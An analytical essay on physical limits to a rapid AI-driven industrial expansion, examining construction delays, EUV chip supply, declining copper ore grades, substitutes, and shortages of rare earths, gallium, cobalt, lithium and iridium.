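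Repeating a design was not enough to lower the cost of nuclear plants in the United States. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from outside the reactor hardware, including from supervising workers. Vogtle 4 is weaker evidence about copying because construction started before anyone had finished a reactor of its design.

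Copying a proven reactor seems to prevent the worst delays, but it doesn't make construction fast. After more than a decade of practice, South Korea had shortened construction time by only five months.

### How much growth a delay costs

Suppose an economy would grow at rate a if new factories started working immediately, but each one takes T years to build. The factories that open today then use materials from T years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−g·T), so growth falls to

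g = a·exp(−g·T)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because an economy that grows more slowly changes less during the wait. The table gives the solutions for a = 0.8, which is close to Binder's estimate for wartime-style operation before he accounts for delays or poorer resources.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 |
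| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 |

A two-year delay cuts this economy's growth by more than half. The same delay would reduce growth of 3% a year only to 2.8%. Materials tied up in an unfinished building can't help make more machines, which slows growth more when machines can multiply quickly. Delay also reduces the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54.

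The formula overstates the loss if T is the whole construction period, because builders use materials gradually. If they spread the work evenly, materials sit in the unfinished factory for about half the construction time on average, so a four-year project counts as a two-year delay. The average may be even shorter for a chip plant, because machines account for most of the cost and builders install them late.

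Most equipment also takes less time to make and install than a building does to construct. When Binder delays only structures, which are about half of all capital, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.68 with a six-month delay, 0.60 with a one-year delay and 0.49 with a two-year delay. These delays are average waits, so the two-year case would apply if structures typically took four years to build. Growth would still be fast in that case, with a doubling time of 1.4 years.

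Delays also lengthen the slow start, when the economy has to build up heavy industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder found that converting or scrapping existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing.

### Whether chips would hold back everything else

Robots and data centres need chips, so a chip shortage could slow the whole economy. A commenter on Binder's first post expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. They doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry so complex and with such long lead times, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

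Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's capital, even if chips turn out to be expensive, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He added that he had not studied the sector in detail.

His argument about cost is sound. Suppose the economy grows at 0.59 a year and a chip plant takes four years to build. By the time the plant opens, the economy will be more than ten times larger, so chipmakers have to start building for ten times today's demand. The money they spend early could have grown elsewhere, which makes each plant effectively four times as expensive. But if chip plants were 2% of all capital, paying four times as much for them would reduce growth only from 0.59 to about 0.56.

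Even with enough money, a builder cannot buy machines that nobody has made yet. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The Samsung engineer estimates that it makes about 65 a year and sells them for roughly $300 million each, with a lead time of 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the chip plant.

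Demand has since grown faster than ASML can expand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company sold 113 new lithography machines of all types in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86 in the second. Quarterly sales were €11.7 billion, up from €7.5 billion a year earlier (ASML, 2025), though some of the increase came from servicing and upgrading older machines. Niederste-Berg's *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* goes further than ASML's forecast of excess demand in 2027 and 2028, reporting that the company's EUV capacity is sold out until 2029. A new customer might therefore wait more than two years, but would spend most of that time in a queue.

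ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027 and is looking for ways to add more than another 30% in 2028. That would mean an increase from about 70 machines in 2026 to roughly 90 in 2027 and at least 118 in 2028. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a slower forecast of about 100 a year by 2030. Even at 30% a year, output would take 2.6 years to double and almost nine years to grow tenfold.

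The Samsung engineer expects AI to change this very little. The engineer estimates that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%, if AI did all office work ten times as fast as people and capable humanoid robots were also available. The engineer calls this a guess. The estimate covers about the time needed to build one plant, so it is weak evidence about later growth. The engineer would reconsider if ASML increased production from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which is well beyond its current plans.

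ASML could grow that fast only if its suppliers expanded too. The German company Zeiss, for example, is the only maker of the mirrors for EUV machines. Automation would help these suppliers more if they were short of skilled workers than if they were waiting for specialised machines of their own. Commercial caution may also explain part of the slow growth, since a supplier that expands for a boom could be left with an idle factory when the boom ends.

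How soon a shortage would matter depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. According to estimates in the notes on Patel's interview, 3.5 EUV machines can support one gigawatt of AI chips, and the roughly 700 machines that will exist by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts. Binder assumes that a server uses 12 kilowatts and does the work of about 130 people. At that rate, 200 gigawatts would replace about two billion workers, which should be enough for the first doubling. If each worker took ten times as much computing to replace, 200 gigawatts would replace only about 200 million.

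Later doublings would be harder. Once the existing machines were fully occupied, chip production would have to double as often as the rest of the economy, and growth of 30% a year would be far too slow.

The economy could also use older chips. Another commenter on Binder's post pointed out that chips with larger features might be much easier to scale up. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, was made without EUV machines. It does roughly a third as many calculations per second as the H100, the chip in Binder's example server, so replacing the same number of workers would take about three times as many chips and nearly twice as much electricity. Older lithography machines are in short supply too, and ASML's planned 30% increase for 2027 also covers the most advanced of them. But chipmakers could copy the plants that make older chips without waiting for more EUV machines.

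## What happens to mining as ores get poorer

A builder who copies a factory can reuse the drawings and order the same machines, but each new mine has to work a different body of rock. Companies usually mine rich and accessible deposits first, so later mines tend to get less metal from each tonne of rock. *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion* (Fizaine and Court, 2015) cites figures showing that the average copper grade in Australia fell from nearly 23% in the mid-nineteenth century to less than 2% in 2006.

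An ore's grade is the share of it that is the wanted metal. At a grade of 0.5%, about today's average for copper, a mine has to process 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, even if it recovers all the metal. At 0.25%, it has to process 400 tonnes.

### From rock to metal

At most copper mines, explosives and excavators break up the rock, and trucks haul the ore to a mill. Crushers reduce it to pieces 15 to 20 millimetres across, and grinding machines turn those into powder. The mill separates the copper-bearing grains from the rest, usually by flotation, in which the grains stick to air bubbles and rise. This produces a concentrate that is about 30% copper. A smelter turns the concentrate into metal that is 99% pure, and electrical refining raises that to 99.99%.

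Every step up to the concentrate handles all the ore, so its cost per tonne of copper roughly doubles when the grade halves. The smelter receives much the same concentrate whatever the ore's grade, so its costs stay the same. The table gives the energy used at each stage in megajoules per kilogram of copper. It is based on figures that *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) collected for eight mines run by the American company Freeport-McMoRan. For grinding, the table uses the middle of the range.

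| Stage | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and hauling | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing and grinding | 9.4 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| Flotation and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting and refining | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Total | 34.9 | 53.3 | 89.4 |

Halving the grade from 0.5% to 0.25% doubles the energy used before smelting, but raises the total by only 68%.

Handling more rock also takes more trucks, crushers and mills, so Binder assumes that the equipment a mine needs per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade.

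### How steep the relation is

Researchers often express energy use per tonne of metal as a power of ore grade. With an exponent of −1, halving the grade doubles the energy; with an exponent of −0.6, it raises the energy by about half.

Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found an exponent of −0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.78. But that exponent mostly reflects differences between metals, such as iron being mined from rich ore and gold from very poor ore, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the ore of one metal gets poorer. For copper alone, they show a steeper exponent of −0.857, based on another team's life-cycle calculation that includes smelting.

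Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a much steeper relation between ore grade and energy use in 191 observations from 28 copper operations. For surface mines 300 metres deep, their fitted equation gives 52 megajoules per kilogram of copper in concentrate at a grade of 0.5%, 95 at 0.4% and 255 at 0.3%. If energy were inversely proportional to grade, the last two figures would be 65 and 87.

Binder's rule does lie between these two studies, as he says, but they are very far apart at low grades. Extending Koppelaar and Koppelaar's equation to a grade of 0.15% would multiply energy use by about 250, while Binder's rule would multiply it by 3.3.

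We have good reasons not to extend the equation that far. Poorer ore can need finer grinding, which nearly doubles energy use in the life-cycle calculation, and deeper mines use about 7% more electricity for every extra 100 metres. These effects might explain a factor of two or three, but not 250. Mines have also operated at grades near the bottom of this range. At Highland Valley in Canada, the grade fell from 0.47% in 1988 to 0.30% in 2012, according to the International Copper Association.

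Some mines avoid fine grinding by dissolving the copper with acid, though this method suits only some ores. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant link between ore grade and energy use at these mines.

Records over time show a smaller rise in energy use per tonne. *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (2016) reports that the average grade at copper mines fell by about 25% in ten years, while their energy use rose by 46%. Binder cites these figures for Chile between 2003 and 2013, but leaves out that production also rose by 30%. Energy use per tonne therefore rose by only about 12%, compared with the 33% his rule predicts.

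Newer data show a faster increase. *Exploring the effects of mineral depletion on renewable energy technologies* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) cites Chilean Copper Commission reports that energy use per tonne rose by 60% between 2001 and 2019, or about 2.6% a year. Mines also adopted better equipment over that period, so the increase would probably have been larger without it.

Binder's rule is reasonable for the grades that companies mine today. For grades below about 0.3%, there is much less evidence, and the rule could be too optimistic.

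### Copper for a larger economy

Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and that nearly all of it is still in use. Building a second copy of everything would therefore take about that much again. The table combines this with his estimates of how poor the ore would become. The last column gives the equipment needed per tonne of copper, relative to today.

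| Size of economy | New copper needed, billion tonnes | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | 79 | No estimate | No estimate |

Known designs should work for the first doubling, since Highland Valley has already mined poorer ore than the doubling would require. Binder puts the practical limit for ordinary milling and flotation at about 0.2%. Ore would fall to that grade when the economy is between five and ten times its present size.

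The amount of copper in the ground suggests a similar limit. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), that identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes in 2015 and that undiscovered ones may hold another 3.5 billion. Binder gives the identified amount as 1.5 billion tonnes in one part of his series and 2.1 billion in another, which includes 600 million tonnes already mined.

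The USGS's estimated total of 5 billion tonnes of copper would last until the economy was about seven times its present size, or 2.8 doublings. A hundredfold economy would need about 16 times that much copper.

Both the demand and the supply in this comparison are uncertain. If a third of all the copper ever mined has been lost, the stock in use is only about 530 million tonnes, and an economy ten times as large would need 4.8 billion tonnes more, which is close to the estimated supply. Estimates of the supply also tend to grow. In 1970 geologists put all remaining copper resources at 1.6 billion tonnes, including 280 million tonnes of reserves, the part that companies could extract profitably at the time. Mines have produced about 712 million tonnes since then, yet reserves have grown to 980 million tonnes, according to USGS (2026).

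Reserves are a poor measure of what is left, because companies explore only as far ahead as they need to. The estimate of total resources could also grow again. But even if it tripled to 15 billion tonnes, it would support an economy only about 20 times today's size, which is about one and a half doublings more than the current estimate would support.

Mines would also have to expand faster than the rest of industry at first. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and the first doubling of industry would need 35 years of that output. In Binder's model of the transition, that doubling takes four to five years, so mines would have to produce an average of 160 to 200 million tonnes a year, seven to nine times today's output.

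The cost of that expansion looks manageable. According to S&P Global (2025), the Kamoa-Kakula mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cost $10,177 per tonne of yearly capacity, among the lowest for current projects. At that price, another 180 million tonnes of capacity would cost about $1.8 trillion, compared with the $34 trillion at which Binder values the capital stock of US industry. Most new mines would cost more, partly because of poorer ore. Companies would also have to find the undiscovered deposits first, which could take longer than building the mines.

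### The mineralogical barrier

In ores, copper forms its own minerals, and a mill can separate their grains from the surrounding rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside common silicate minerals, at an average concentration of a few thousandths of a percent. To extract these atoms, a plant would have to break down the rock chemically.

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that there is very little rock between these two extremes. If he was right, a chart of how much copper exists at each grade would have two peaks, a small one for ores and a huge one for ordinary rock. He called the gap between them the mineralogical barrier. It would apply to scarce metals such as copper, zinc, lead and gold, but not to abundant ones such as iron and aluminium. Binder puts the barrier for copper at a grade of about 0.1% and reports estimates that energy use would jump by a factor of 100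 to 1,000 below it.

The barrier matters most for a hundredfold economy. Without it, mines could keep moving to poorer ore at a steadily rising cost. Ore with 0.05% copper would need about ten times as much equipment per tonne of copper as today's ore, which an automated economy might well be able to afford. With the barrier, the same amount of copper could cost hundreds of times as much.

The evidence for Skinner's idea is incomplete. Copper in silicates is clearly much harder to extract, but Aramendia and colleagues write that geologists do not know whether the distribution of metals has one peak or two. Companies have little reason to survey rock far too poor to sell.

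In *The mineral question*, Bardi (2013) considered the barrier a serious obstacle in principle but thought existing mines were still far from it. That is reassuring at ordinary growth rates. But if the economy doubled every year, mines would be close to the barrier after little more than three doublings, according to Binder's estimates.

### Why iron is different

Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, and its ores contain 30% to 65% iron. Switching from the richest of these ores to the poorest would only about double the rock processed per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that extracting ten times as much iron would raise the equipment needed per tonne by at most 40%. Machines and buildings contain far more steel than copper, so in that respect the outlook for iron matters more. Fizaine and Court estimate that steel production uses 6.5% of the world's energy, and copper production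 only 0.1% to 0.2%.

Binder concludes that geology would not limit the iron supply at any plausible scale. That seems right for an economy up to ten times today's size, but less certain for a larger one. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, and known deposits contain at least 260 billion tonnes of iron. An economy ten times today's size would need about as much iron as those deposits contain, and supplying one a hundred times today's size would mean finding much more or using rock that nobody now counts as ore.

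Even ordinary rock is far richer in iron than today's copper ores are in copper. At 5% iron, a mine would process 20 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal, a tenth of what copper mines process now. However, much of that iron is in silicates, so steelmakers would probably need new methods to extract it.

### What poorer ore does to the growth rate

The toy economy described earlier needs 1.25 machines for every machine it makes in a year. Suppose 0.05 of those 1.25 machines, or 4%, are in mines, which is about the share Binder estimates for mining in the supply chain for new equipment. The table shows what happens if poorer ore multiplies the number of machines needed in mines while everything else stays the same.

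| Machines needed in mines, relative to today | Total machines needed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 3.3 | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.20 | 0.06 | 11 |

Mining is such a small part of the economy that growth hardly slows at first. If mines needed ten times as many machines as today, the economy would still double in less than a year and a half. Growth then falls quickly, and it stops when mines need about 176 times as many machines, because the economy can then only replace the machines that wear out.

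Binder's full model of the US economy gives a similar result for the first few doublings. He assumes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these reduce the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77, which adds roughly eight days to the doubling time. He applies a much larger reduction for mines and wells together, mainly because of oil and gas.

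The rows for 10 and 100 in the table assume that every metal gets harder to mine by the same factor. If only copper mining needed 100 times as many machines, and it had started with half of all mining equipment, the toy economy would double in about four years. That would be a severe slowdown, but still faster growth than any large economy has sustained.

Power sources contain metal, so poorer ore also raises the energy needed to build them. Fizaine and Court found that if the grade of a single metal declined, the net energy from renewable and nuclear plants would change little unless the grade became very low, but that the loss could be large if all metals became much scarcer at once. Aramendia and colleagues argue that this overstates the problem, because the calculation raises the energy needed to smelt each tonne of metal as well as the energy needed to mine it. When they raised only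 the mining energy, the share of a wind or solar plant's output left after subtracting the energy used to build and run it fell by less than 3 percentage points by 2060. In their fastest scenario, mining energy per tonne rises by 2.9% a year, which would triple it in 38 years. That increase is close to Binder's multiplier for copper in an economy ten times as large.

### Depletion and better technology

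Bardi is much more pessimistic. He argues that poorer ore takes more energy to process while fossil fuels become more expensive to extract, and that these trends reinforce each other. With unlimited energy, people could extract every metal they needed from ordinary rock, but he thinks this would take far more energy than we can supply. He expected industry to face fundamental changes in the "non-remote future". The mining researcher Simon Michaux has similarly argued that known metal reserves are too small to build even one generation of replacements for today's fossil-fuel system. His argument depends heavily on reserves, which have grown even as companies mined them.

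Bardi thought that high metal prices already showed the effects of depletion. Prices since then do not clearly support him. In 2013 dollars, copper peaked at $9,270 a tonne in 2011 and fell to about $6,000 in 2015. The London price averaged about $9,700 in 2025, or roughly $7,000 in 2013 dollars. US prices reached a nominal record that year, but Flanagan reports that analysts attributed this mainly to tariff uncertainty. Lower grades do cause trouble at individual mines and contributed to a 5% fall in US copper production in 2025.

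Average ore grades can fall even while rich deposits remain, because companies start mining poor rock when a new method makes it profitable. Between 1900 and 1999, the average copper grade fell from about 2% to 0.8%, yet the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 70%. Bardi himself accepts that markets have so far influenced the grades of mined ores more than geology has.

Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that better mining technology has let miners use poorer ore without major increases in energy use. Their claim fits the twentieth century better than recent experience in Chile. Aramendia and colleagues cite research that found depletion outweighed technical progress between 1970 and 2010.

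Copper became cheaper because engineers invented flotation and acid leaching and built much larger machines. An economy that only copied existing designs would keep those methods and could use ore that would have been worthless in 1900, but it could not count on new improvements to offset further falls in ore grade.

### Replacing copper with aluminium

The economy could also use less copper by replacing some of it with aluminium. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness and is about a third as dense. An aluminium cable that carries the same current therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which would be acceptable in most factories but more of a problem inside a robot's wrist.

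Many of the other substitutes are also familiar products. Flanagan lists aluminium for car radiators and refrigeration tubes, optical fibre for telephone and data cables, and plastic for water pipes. Copper would still be available for jobs where space is tight.

The energy needed to make aluminium is a weak reason not to substitute it for copper. Fizaine and Court estimate that making aluminium takes 212 gigajoules a tonne, so the half tonne that replaces a tonne of copper takes 106 gigajoules. Their curve for copper gives about 140 gigajoules for a tonne from 0.5% ore. Other estimates for copper are as low as 33 gigajoules a tonne, probably because they assume richer ore, so copper may still take less energy than aluminium at some mines. It would lose that advantage as grades fell.

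Aluminium is also far more abundant than copper, at about 8% of the crust. Binder cites resources of 55 to 75 billion tonnes of bauxite, the main aluminium ore. At four to five tonnes of bauxite per tonne of metal, that is enough for 11 to 19 billion tonnes of aluminium, compared with roughly 1.5 billion tonnes made so far. An economy ten times as large would need about 13.5 billion tonnes more for aluminium's usual uses, and another 3.6 billion if aluminium replaced all the new copper. Bauxite might therefore run short at about the same scale as copper.

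There is no known barrier to making aluminium from materials other than bauxite. Clays and several common rocks contain enormous amounts of aluminium, and refineries in Russia already produce alumina, the raw material for smelting, from a rock called nepheline. Builders could copy those plants, at a higher cost, without waiting for a new process.

The economy's need for new copper would then depend on how many uses could switch to substitutes. If substitutes replaced copper in three-quarters of new uses, an economy ten times as large would need only 1.8 billion tonnes, well within the USGS estimate. At the same rate of substitution, an economy a hundred times as large would need about 20 billion tonnes. To stay within the estimate, it would have to replace copper in about 94% of new uses, including many where engineers now choose it because space is tight.

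## Minor metals at ten and a hundred times today's demand

Copper has a cheap and familiar substitute in most of its uses, but many metals that industry uses in far smaller amounts do not. Gallium goes into lasers, LEDs and radio chips, and the world produced only about 900 tonnes of it in 2025, according to the USGS summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026).

Gallium is a by-product metal, so companies obtain it while mining something else. Most of it comes from bauxite, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. A higher gallium price encourages refineries to recover more of the gallium that already passes through them, but it gives nobody a reason to open a bauxite mine, because gallium would bring in so little of the mine's income.

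The supply of a by-product metal falls behind when demand for it grows faster than production of the main metal. This would not matter much if every industry grew tenfold together, because mining of the main ores, such as bauxite, would grow tenfold too. But an industrial explosion would start with very few robots and need billions, so demand for the by-products used in them could easily grow faster than production of the main metals.

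Most minor metals also come from refineries in very few countries. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* puts the leading country's share of refining at an average of 70% across the main energy minerals. China's share of gallium refining is 99%.

Designers usually choose a minor metal for one special property, so replacing it can mean redesigning the whole machine. But each machine uses so little of the metal that buyers can afford very high prices. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths, the metals in strong magnets, would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. Buyers could therefore pay for poor ores and wasteful methods, which makes geological scarcity less of a threat. A factory would still have to stop if it could not get the metal at any price.

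The table shows how long known supplies would last if yearly output rose to ten or a hundred times today's. The figures for rare earths and cobalt come from two more USGS summaries, *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) and *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026). Binder collected the figures for nickel and lithium.

| Metal | Yearly output, tonnes | Known supply, million tonnes | Years at 10 times | Years at 100 times |
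|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths (as oxides) | 390,000 | 85 (reserves) | 22 | 2 |
| Nickel | 3,700,000 | 350 (resources) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Cobalt | 310,000 | 25 (resources on land) | 8 | 0.8 |
| Lithium | 240,000 | 115 (resources) | 48 | 5 |
| Gallium | 900 | 1 (in bauxite) | 111 | 11 |

These supply estimates will probably grow, as those for copper have. But rapid building could raise yearly demand for these metals, as for copper, to ten times today's level long before the economy is ten times as large.

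### Magnets for a billion robots

Most electric robots have motors with neodymium magnets, which are made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. These are the strongest permanent magnets on the market, so the motors can be small and light. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals that usually occur together.

Robot makers seldom publish the weight of their magnets. A rough estimate is 2 kilograms per humanoid, or about 90 grams for each of the roughly 22 geared joints in Denain and Rivière's basic design. A robot with elaborate hands might need twice as much.

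Today's mines could support an estimated 220,000 tonnes of magnets a year if all their neodymium and praseodymium went into magnets. These two metals typically make up about a fifth of mined rare earths, and a kilogram of magnet takes about 0.35 kilograms of their oxides.

| Humanoids built | Magnets needed, tonnes | Compared with a year's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20,000 | 9% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 90% |
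| 1 billion | 2,000,000 | 9 times |

Denain and Rivière put the top of the plausible range for 2030 at ten million robots a year, and magnet supply would not prevent that. The 250 million robots needed to replace a billion workers would use a little over two years' supply of magnets. Shulman's billion robots a year would need nine times the present annual supply and would compete for magnets with electric vehicles and wind turbines.

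There is enough ore for this. Known reserves contain enough neodymium and praseodymium for about 24 billion robots, if nothing else used them. Mines and separation plants would have to expand enormously, but engineers already know how to build both.

### The trouble with dysprosium

Neodymium magnets can lose their magnetism when they get hot, so manufacturers add dysprosium, a much scarcer rare earth. According to Binder, it makes up 2% to 4% of the weight of high-temperature magnets. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar.

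Rare earths occur together in ore, in proportions that miners cannot choose. A company that mines more dysprosium also digs up more cerium and lanthanum, which are already so plentiful that they are cheap. In 2025 a kilogram of lanthanum oxide cost $1.00 and cerium oxide $1.71, while neodymium oxide cost $73. Dysprosium oxide cost $239, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston 2026).

Binder estimates that miners would have to extract 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for every tonne of dysprosium. If magnets contain 3% dysprosium, each robot needs 60 grams, so 100 million robots need 6,000 tonnes. Supplying that would mean extracting 300,000 to 600,000 tonnes of rare earths, which is roughly the world's whole output today. A billion robots would require extracting 3 to 6 million tonnes.

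A billion robots would need about 3.5 million tonnes of neodymium. Mining it could also supply much of the dysprosium, but only if the ore contains enough. Hard-rock deposits usually contain far less dysprosium than clays do.

Nobody would buy most of the other rare earths, so miners would have to store or dump them. This would be wasteful but affordable. Rare-earth concentrate from American producers was worth about $4.70 per kilogram of oxide in 2025. At that price, buying 100 kilograms of oxide for every kilogram of dysprosium would cost $28 per robot. Separating the metals costs more, but even ten times that sum would be less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 robot.

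The size of the clay deposits is a more serious uncertainty, because the USGS has no reserve figure for Myanmar. If the deposits prove small, magnet makers could use less dysprosium. An existing process, grain boundary diffusion, concentrates it at the edges of the magnet's crystals, where it is most effective. Motors that stay cool need very little.

### Motors with weaker magnets or none

Ferrite magnets are mostly iron oxide and contain no rare earths. Factories already mass-produce them for loudspeakers and cheap motors. Energy product measures the magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can supply, and Binder puts ferrite's at about a tenth of neodymium's. Energy product rises with the square of the magnet's field, so a ferrite magnet's field is about a third as strong. A motor of the same size and shape with ferrite magnets would produce roughly a third of the turning force.

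Induction motors need no permanent magnets, because electric currents magnetise the moving part. They have driven pumps, fans and conveyors for more than a century, and Tesla used them in its early cars. They are usually heavier and less efficient than motors with neodymium magnets.

The extra weight hardly matters in machines that stay in one place, so builders could buy the older kind of motor for those. It matters much more in a robot's arm, where the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow, wrist and fingers. If those motors get heavier, the shoulder motor has to be larger too.

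A robot without rare earths would be a new design built from known parts. Engineers could put the motors in its body and move the fingers with cables, or use hydraulics, as Boston Dynamics did in its Atlas humanoid until 2024. The design would take engineering work and testing, but no new physics or materials.

A less drastic option is to save neodymium for the joints that need it most. If each robot had neodymium magnets only in its hands and forearms, half a kilogram in total, today's supply would be enough for about 440 million robots a year.

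### Gallium for chips

Processors and memory chips are mainly silicon. Gallium compounds work better than silicon in lasers, LEDs and some radio and power chips, so data centres need gallium mostly for their optical links and power supplies.

Gallium refineries could already make 1,700 tonnes a year, nearly twice what they produce now. To make more than that, companies would have to equip more bauxite refineries to recover gallium. The world mines about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contain roughly 22,500 tonnes of gallium. Refineries capture 4% of this, so a tenfold increase would mean capturing 40%.

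Even perfect recovery would allow only 25 times today's output. A hundredfold increase would need at least four times as much bauxite, which an economy replacing copper with aluminium might well be mining anyway.

Silicon is the main existing substitute for gallium. Schnebele reports that silicon amplifiers compete with gallium ones in mid-range phones, and that indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers. Silicon chips generally waste more power than gallium ones at high frequencies and voltages. Many military uses have no effective substitute, so they would need either gallium or a newly invented substitute.

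### Cobalt, nickel and lithium for batteries

Many lithium-ion batteries contain cobalt and nickel. At ten times today's output, known land resources of either metal would last less than a decade.

Cobalt is mainly a by-product of copper and nickel mining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 73% of the world's supply in 2025, mostly from copper deposits. Replacing copper with aluminium would therefore make cobalt scarcer, although it would make gallium more plentiful.

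Iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt or nickel, and Ewing notes that they already have a significant share of the Chinese market. They typically store a quarter to a third less energy per kilogram than batteries made with those metals. That would shorten the range of a truck or the working time of a mobile robot, but it makes little difference to a battery beside a power station.

Cobalt is harder to replace in jet-engine alloys and in the hard metal used for cutting tools. Ewing lists nickel alloys and ceramics as possible substitutes, but warns that replacing cobalt can reduce performance or raise costs. Poorer cutting tools would slow down machine shops, which an industrial explosion would need in great numbers.

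Most nickel goes into stainless steel, so switching to nickel-free batteries would not save enough of it. Steelmakers already sell stainless grades that replace much of the nickel with manganese, and others that contain almost no nickel. These grades are often less resistant to corrosion or harder to weld, so chemical plants would still need some of the usual stainless steel.

Iron-phosphate batteries still need lithium. Known lithium resources would last 48 years at ten times today's output but five years at a hundred times. Manufacturers have begun to sell sodium batteries, which need no lithium but are heavier for the same energy. All these battery substitutes are existing designs, so a shortage would make batteries heavier and reduce their performance, but growth could continue without a new invention.

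### Iridium for electrolysers

Iridium would run short much sooner. It comes mainly from platinum mines, and the world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year. One type of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt of capacity. A year's entire output would be enough for about 19 gigawatts, and building 1,000 gigawatts would take more than 50 years' output.

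An automated economy might want far more electrolysers than that, because hydrogen can replace coal in ironmaking and natural gas in fertiliser plants. It could copy alkaline electrolysers in large numbers. These need no platinum-group metals and have been in industrial use since the early twentieth century, though they take up more space and usually adjust more slowly to changes in power, which is a drawback with solar electricity.

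The alternative is to keep the iridium design but use less iridium in it. A tenfold cut would allow about 190 gigawatts a year, but engineers would have to invent better catalysts. They would need this invention only to keep using the more convenient machine, since hydrogen can be produced with other designs.

### Nodules on the sea floor

The deep ocean contains large amounts of nickel and cobalt in nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal oxides that lie loose on the seabed. Binder cites an estimate of 21 billion tonnes of nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific 4 to 6 kilometres deep. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel and 50 million tonnes of cobalt.

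At ten times today's output, nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone would add about seven years' supply of nickel and 16 years' supply of cobalt. At a hundred times, they would supply either metal for less than two years. Ewing gives a figure of 5 billion tonnes for cobalt in nodules worldwide, but that would require the equivalent of a hundred Clarion-Clipperton Zones, so the figure is a poor basis for planning.

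A vehicle vacuums up the nodules and a pipe carries them to a ship, with no drilling or blasting. Companies had tested collectors by 2025, but nobody had run one commercially, so there was no working mine to copy. The first mine's operators would have to show that their machines could survive for years under several kilometres of water. Binder considers regulation the main obstacle, because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its mining rules by 2025, but this underestimates the engineering.

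### Shortages caused by governments

The recent shortages of minor metals came mainly from export controls. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. Germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) gives figures that show how strongly the controls affected the market.

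| Year | China's germanium metal exports, January to September, tonnes | Average European price for the year, dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.7 | 1,392 |
| 2024 | 18.8 | 1,991 |
| 2025 | 7.5 | 4,100 |

Exports fell by about 80% in two years while the price almost tripled. Gallium users fared better. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though the ban was in force for most of the year. The average price rose by about 30%, and reported American consumption hardly changed. The ban made gallium more expensive, but manufacturers could still get it through other countries.

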